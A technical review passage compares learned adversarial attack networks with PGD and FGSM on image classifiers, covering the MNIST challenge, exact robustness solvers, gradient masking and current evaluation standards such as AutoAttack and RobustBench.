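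*AdvAD* (2025) makes nearly invisible changes to an existing photograph and was tested on four adversarially trained classifiers, including two recent designs (Swin and ConvNeXt). It borrows the step-by-step procedure of a diffusion model but has no trained network of its own. The paper suggests that this unusual procedure may help it fool classifiers trained against common attacks. If so, the advantage comes from how AdvAD searches, since it learns nothing from other images.

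## Comparison with many-step attacks, a public challenge and exact solvers

Hamm and Mehra reported no PGD results for the classifiers that AttNet defeated. Mądry and colleagues, however, ran PGD against their own FGSM-trained MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.3, and the attack fooled those classifiers on essentially every digit.

### PGD against classifiers trained with FGSM

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network and doubled its size four times. The smallest version had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 fully connected units. The largest had 32, 64 and 1,024. When they trained these networks on FGSM images, the networks had no robustness to PGD. The table gives accuracies for the largest version and for a wider network with twice as many filters.

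| Network | Training | Clean digits | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Ordinary | 99.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Largest | On FGSM images | 92.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Wider | Ordinary | 99.2% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| Wider | On FGSM images | 96.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% |

FGSM training raised accuracy under FGSM from below 10% to above 99% but left accuracy under PGD at zero. PGD needed 40 gradients per digit, about a tenth of the 384 per test digit used to train AttNet. An attack can therefore defeat FGSM-trained classifiers completely without learning from other images.

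These classifiers may have been easier targets than Hamm and Mehra's. The attack budget was ε = 0.3, while the largest in the later version of Hamm and Mehra's MNIST experiments was ε = 0.2. Label leaking was also severe. The largest network was 7 percentage points more accurate on FGSM images than on clean digits, so the attack changed at least 7 of every 100 answers from wrong to right. Hamm and Mehra's MNIST classifiers always made more errors under FGSM than on clean digits. PGD would probably have done well against Adv FGSM80 and Minimax-Grad too, but these results don't establish its exact error rate against them.

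A CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper separates two advantages PGD has over FGSM: PGD computes gradients away from the clean image, and it computes many of them. AttNet's training also does both. A wide FGSM-trained network was 95.1% accurate under FGSM at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues' random-step attack, which computes one gradient at an altered image, reduced this only to 95.0%, while PGD with seven steps reduced it to 0.0%. To defeat this network, the attack had to follow the gradient repeatedly as well as move away from the clean image.

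Mądry and colleagues also trained a second copy of each network from different starting weights and tested it on PGD images computed for the first. These images reduced accuracy to 0.0% for the copy of the wide FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, and to 54.1% for the copy of the largest FGSM-trained MNIST network. Networks trained this way evidently share many weaknesses, which at least on CIFAR-10 affect nearly every image. This may help to explain AttNet's success, because an attack network can learn weaknesses that appear on many images.

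### PGD against classifiers trained with PGD

The same network design behaves very differently after training on PGD images. The next table gives its accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 after this training. Each restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on a digit if any run fools the network.

| Attack | Gradients per digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
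| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The classifier's accuracy is about 6 points higher under FGSM than under the strongest attack in the table, compared with a gap of almost 100 points for the FGSM-trained networks. Each increase in computation still yields a few more adversarial examples, so a single run of PGD overstates the classifier's robustness a little. Transfer attacks did worse than direct ones. The classifier remained 95.7% accurate when the strongest version of PGD was computed on an independently trained copy.

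When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave the same digit for every image, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. The researchers suggest that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between the classes than one that only has to classify unaltered images.

### Is PGD the strongest gradient attack?

PGD may still miss adversarial examples that a learned attack would find. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for any first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss. AttNet and the white-box version of AdvGAN are both first-order attacks, since they train on the classifier's gradients.

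Their evidence comes from running PGD on the same image from many random starting points. For a few test images, they used 100,000 starts each and continued until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two end points, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The surface therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, so an attack does about equally well whichever one it reaches.

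From this they conjecture that no first-order attack will find much higher peaks than PGD does, and they call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist. Runs of a single attack could all miss such a peak, especially a narrow one, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

Whether the conjecture holds also depends on the classifier. *Guidance Through Surrogate* gives a CIFAR-10 example in which PGD fails badly. An 18-layer network was trained with one-step attacks from a random start that could extend to six times the budget. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was about 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with smoothing that lowered the target probability of the correct class to 25%. The paper attributes the increase to gradient masking. Much of the effect disappeared when training used ten attack steps instead of one.

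Even Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST classifier masks its gradients when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change rather than the change per pixel. In their tests under that limit, PGD found few adversarial examples even at a length of 4.5, which is enough to change how a person reads some digits. An attack that uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients, found many more. PGD is thus close to universal only where the loss gradients reliably lead to adversarial examples.

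### The MNIST challenge

A public contest tested the conjecture on one classifier with many attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, published the code and design of a PGD-trained network but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and the organisers ranked the entries by the network's accuracy on them. The organisers released the weights in October 2017 and soon afterwards opened a second ranking for white-box attacks. They stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

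They had also released the weights of a public network, trained in the same way from different starting weights. Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN, the generator with a discriminator, directly against this public network. Its two well-known scores therefore belong to different networks:

| Network | Access to weights | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | FGSM | 95.23% |
| Public | Yes | PGD | 93.66% |
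| Public | Yes | Optimisation attack | 91.69% |
| Public | Yes | AdvGAN | 88.93% |
| Secret | No | PGD on three PGD-trained copies | 93.54% |
| Secret | No | AdvGAN | 92.76% |
| Secret | Yes | FGSM | 96.36% |
| Secret | Yes | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| Secret | Yes | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| Secret | Yes | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| Secret | Yes | PGD with diversified starts | 88.13% |
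| Secret | Yes | Guided Local Attack (best entry) | 88.00% |

In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, AdvGAN beats PGD by almost 5 points. But their PGD result is close to that of a single run on the secret network, where restarts lowered accuracy by a further 2.9 points. Accuracy under AdvGAN is 88.93%, only 0.7 points below accuracy under PGD with 50 restarts. FGSM's results on the two networks differ by 1.1 points, so the 0.7-point gap could easily come from the networks rather than the attacks. AdvGAN seems to be about as strong as PGD with many restarts on this kind of classifier.

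AdvGAN took first place among attacks without access to the weights, but by only 0.8 points. The runner-up, submitted by Florian Tramèr, ran PGD against three copies of the classifier that Tramèr had hardened independently, and used no attack network.

Later white-box entries also gained little. Between November 2017 and August 2021, the classifier's accuracy under the best attack fell from 89.62% to 88.00%, a difference of 162 digits out of 10,000. This supports the conjecture better than agreement among PGD runs does, because the entrants used varied methods and competed to find what PGD had missed. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, beat PGD with 50 restarts by 1.4 points, which is the one mild sign of masking in the ranking.

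### Why a learned attack gains so little here

An attack can improve on FGSM only by finding adversarial examples that FGSM misses. On the FGSM-trained networks, essentially every digit had an adversarial example and FGSM missed nearly all of them, so an attack that searched better, by learning or otherwise, could gain almost 100 percentage points. On the secret challenge network, FGSM fooled the classifier on 3.6% of digits and the best known attack on 12.0%, a gap of 8.4 points.

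An attack network may also be poorly suited to the digits that remain vulnerable. PGD training removes weaknesses that a common pattern can exploit, since PGD would find such a pattern during training. The remaining digits probably lie close to the boundary for individual reasons, such as an open loop or an unusual slant. Running a separate search for each digit allows the attack to adapt to it, while an attack network has to produce all of its changes from one set of weights.

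AttNet had the opposite conditions at the larger MNIST budgets, where it caused error rates near 90% and 100%, consistent with a few patterns that worked on almost every digit. Mądry and colleagues' networks differ from Hamm and Mehra's in size, budget and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training attack. A direct test would train AttNet against a PGD-hardened copy of Hamm and Mehra's classifier.

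### Exact solvers

The challenge cannot show how many digits are vulnerable even though every attack failed on them. An exact solver can find such digits, at least for a small network, and repeating its search with different limits on the size of the change finds the smallest change that makes the network misclassify a digit.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a solver called Reluplex to measure how close an attack comes to this minimum. They tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that makes the classifier output a chosen digit. It repeatedly adjusts the image x′ to reduce

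d(x, x′) + c · max( highest score of any other digit − score of the chosen digit, 0 )

where d is the size of the change and c sets how much fooling the classifier counts. The solver then started from the size of the change that the attack had found. By asking at successive midpoints whether any smaller change would work, it narrowed the minimum to within 0.001.

They took ten MNIST digits and tried to turn each into the nine others, giving 90 problems. The network was tiny for an image classifier, with three hidden layers of 24 units, but the solver still finished only 38 of the problems before PGD training and 81 after it. On the problems it finished, the attack's largest change to any pixel exceeded the true minimum by about 12% on average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result.

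Thirty-five problems had exact answers for both networks:

| Training | Smallest change found by the attack | True minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| PGD | 0.180 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

PGD training raised the average minimum by a factor of 4.2. The gap between the attack's result and the true minimum stayed about the same, but it should have widened if the training had worked mainly by misleading the attack. This is strong evidence of real robustness on this network. On 7 of the 35 problems, however, the hardened network had a smaller minimum than the ordinary one.

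Carlini and colleagues also found that when the attack fell well short, gradient descent had initially moved away from the best solution and settled on a worse one. Random steps before the search helped little, but a small step from the clean image towards the best solution was enough for gradient descent to find it. A better starting direction would therefore have helped the attack more than additional steps. A network trained on many images might supply that direction, although this experiment did not try one.

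### Exact error rates on larger networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact error rates over the whole MNIST test set. Their method suits networks made of linear operations and rectifiers. If a rectifier's input x must lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the solver can represent the output y by four inequalities and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

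- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

For example, let l = −2 and u = 3. With a = 1, the first and last inequalities force y to equal x. With a = 0, the second and third force y to be zero. The two settings describe the rectifier exactly, so the search for an adversarial example becomes a problem with linear constraints and some on-or-off choices. Standard software can solve such problems, though the number of combinations may double with each extra choice.

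Most units need no switch, because the solver can show that no permitted change alters the sign of their input. In one convolutional network with 4,804 rectifiers, trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, only about 121 per image needed a switch at ε = 0.1, and checking a digit took 3.5 seconds on average. A network of the same design trained with PGD had about 546 such units and took 136 seconds per digit.

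The table compares PGD's error with the exact error. Each row describes a separate network trained for the budget shown. The last column gives the share of the network's true errors that PGD missed.

| Training | ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 7% |
| Upper bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Upper bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
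| Upper bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| Upper bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

PGD came within about 3 points of the exact error at budgets up to 0.3, but fell almost 10 points short at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that it was far more likely to fail when the smallest change that would fool the classifier was only just within the budget. This may explain why restarts kept helping on the challenge network even though the final losses were so similar, since a small difference in loss can decide whether an attack succeeds on a digit near the boundary.

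Given these gaps, even a perfect attack would have raised the error on the five networks by at most 10 points over PGD. By comparison, AttNet beat recomputed FGSM by at least 47 points on Hamm and Mehra's two hardened classifiers. But all five networks were trained against a strong attack or an upper bound, and PGD might miss far more on a classifier with heavy masking.

These results don't include an exact error for the challenge network, and computing one would be difficult. For the smaller PGD-trained convolutional network, Tjeng and colleagues could only place the error between 4.21% and 7.21% at ε = 0.1, because the solver ran out of time on some digits. The challenge network is larger, and its perturbation budget is three times as wide.

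### MNIST's almost black-and-white pixels

Even a budget of 0.3 is unusually easy to resist on MNIST because most pixels are black or white, or close to it. In an average image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that a classifier first rounds each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. An attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white pixel to 0.7 at most, so both round back to their original values. Only the 6% in the middle, about 47 pixels, can change the rounded image.

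An ordinary network with this rounding step, and no adversarial training, had an error of at most 11.4% under a many-step white-box attack at ε = 0.3. The best attack on the challenge network caused an error of 12.0%, so a single preprocessing step appears to give about the same protection as PGD training. The comparison may overstate the protection from rounding, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack can easily miss adversarial examples. But the attacker is restricted to about 47 pixels whatever attack they use.

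PGD training seems to find a version of the same trick. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their hardened network, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

max(αx − β, 0)

for some constants α and β, so it ignores any pixel that stays too dark. The network's accuracy also fell sharply when the attack budget rose slightly above 0.3, which suggests that training had fitted the thresholds to that budget.

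Mądry and colleagues had less success when they built the thresholds by hand into networks without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test digit. Rounding may work better because it removes changes to both dark and bright pixels, while their filters flatten only changes to dark ones.

FGSM training's failure on MNIST is more striking because a simple robust solution existed. At ε = 0.2, Hamm and Mehra's largest MNIST budget in the later version, rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would leave an attacker only the pixels between 0.3 and 0.7. Their FGSM-trained classifiers still had errors of 100% under AttNet.

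This kind of robustness may also have little to do with recognising digits well. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a thresholding classifier that resists changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel. Within that limit, an attacker can alter an image until people read a different digit, while the classifier still gives the original answer with high confidence. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that MNIST was far from solved, because every existing network could be fooled by changes that were either small or meaningless to a person. A low error at ε = 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of robustness at other limits or on harder images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' best PGD-trained network was 87.3% accurate on clean photographs and 45.8% under 20-step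 PGD.

### A distinct kind of attack, or PGD paid for in advance?

Hamm and Mehra treat learned attacks as a separate class. Unlike PGD, a trained attack network needs no access to the classifier, and it can combine information from many images. Carlini and colleagues' finding about starting directions suggests that a learned guess could also serve as the starting point for a search, leading it to solutions that random starts miss.

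*Guidance Through Surrogate* shows that a second network can help a search in this way. Its attack still searches separately on each image, but uses the outputs of an unmasked classifier as a guide. The paper reports results as good as AutoAttack's, with less computation and no random restarts. The second network is an ordinary classifier rather than a trained attacker, so the result supports outside guidance but not attack networks in particular.

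The other view is that an attack network does roughly what PGD does, but with most of the computation done beforehand, in training. Both attacks climb the same loss using gradients at altered images, so their computation can be compared by counting gradients. AttNet's training used 3.84 million gradients of the classifier. PGD with 40 steps per image would use that many after 96,000 images, so it would need less computation to attack the 10,000 MNIST test digits. With 100 steps and 50 restarts, PGD would reach the same total after only 768 images. Training an attack network can therefore save much computation if the attacker has many images or would otherwise need many restarts.

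The attacker gives up some strength. On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, AttNet did worse than even FGSM at the smallest budget, and several of its error rates on MNIST stopped near 90%. This loss is not inevitable, since AdvGAN matched PGD with restarts on the challenge design, but doing so took a more elaborate generator and training method.

The results on FGSM-trained classifiers fit this second view better. PGD, which involves no learning, defeated these classifiers completely, and learned attacks lose most of their advantage when they are compared with PGD instead of FGSM. The case for a distinct class would be stronger if an attack network fooled a classifier on many digits where PGD with restarts failed, but none of the MNIST results here shows this.

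### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers no longer treat resistance to FGSM as adequate evidence of robustness. AutoAttack, the suite behind the 2026 scores in *FastAT Benchmark*, has become a common standard for testing a defence under a fixed budget. It runs four attacks:

- two forms of PGD that choose their own step sizes, with different losses
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier
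- Square Attack, the random search from the MNIST challenge

An image counts as robust only if every attack in the suite fails on it. *Guidance Through Surrogate* criticises the suite for making many queries and for using information about which images it has already fooled, which a real attacker might not have. These criticisms matter less for a defender, who has full access to the classifier and wants to know the worst case.

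RobustBench publicly ranks defences by their AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It uses the same attacks for every entry, which avoids the problem in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, where AdvGAN's apparent advantage depended on the strength of the PGD baseline. RobustBench restricts defences that randomise their outputs, block gradients or run an optimisation for each image, because a standard set of attacks can greatly overestimate their robustness.

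Testing such defences requires an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs after studying how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on obfuscated gradients are an example. An evaluator may also write a loss that targets a defence's weak point. Adaptive attacks are useful for ordinary classifiers too, since a fixed suite of attacks can miss a weakness that its designers did not anticipate.

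Researchers now use FGSM mainly to generate training images with little computation and to test classifiers for a specific weakness. A classifier that is much more accurate under FGSM than under PGD has not learned to resist the wider set of changes that PGD can make, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. AutoAttack includes no learned attack networks. They are more common in research on transfer, where the attacker cannot compute the target's gradients, and in defences that train a generator alongside the classifier.

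An evaluator can still add an attack network trained against the finished classifier. Every altered image that stays within the budget and fools the classifier is a valid adversarial example, however the attacker found it. If the network fails, the evaluator learns much less, because AdvGAN's success rate on undefended MNIST classifiers varied by 12 points when only its training loss changed.
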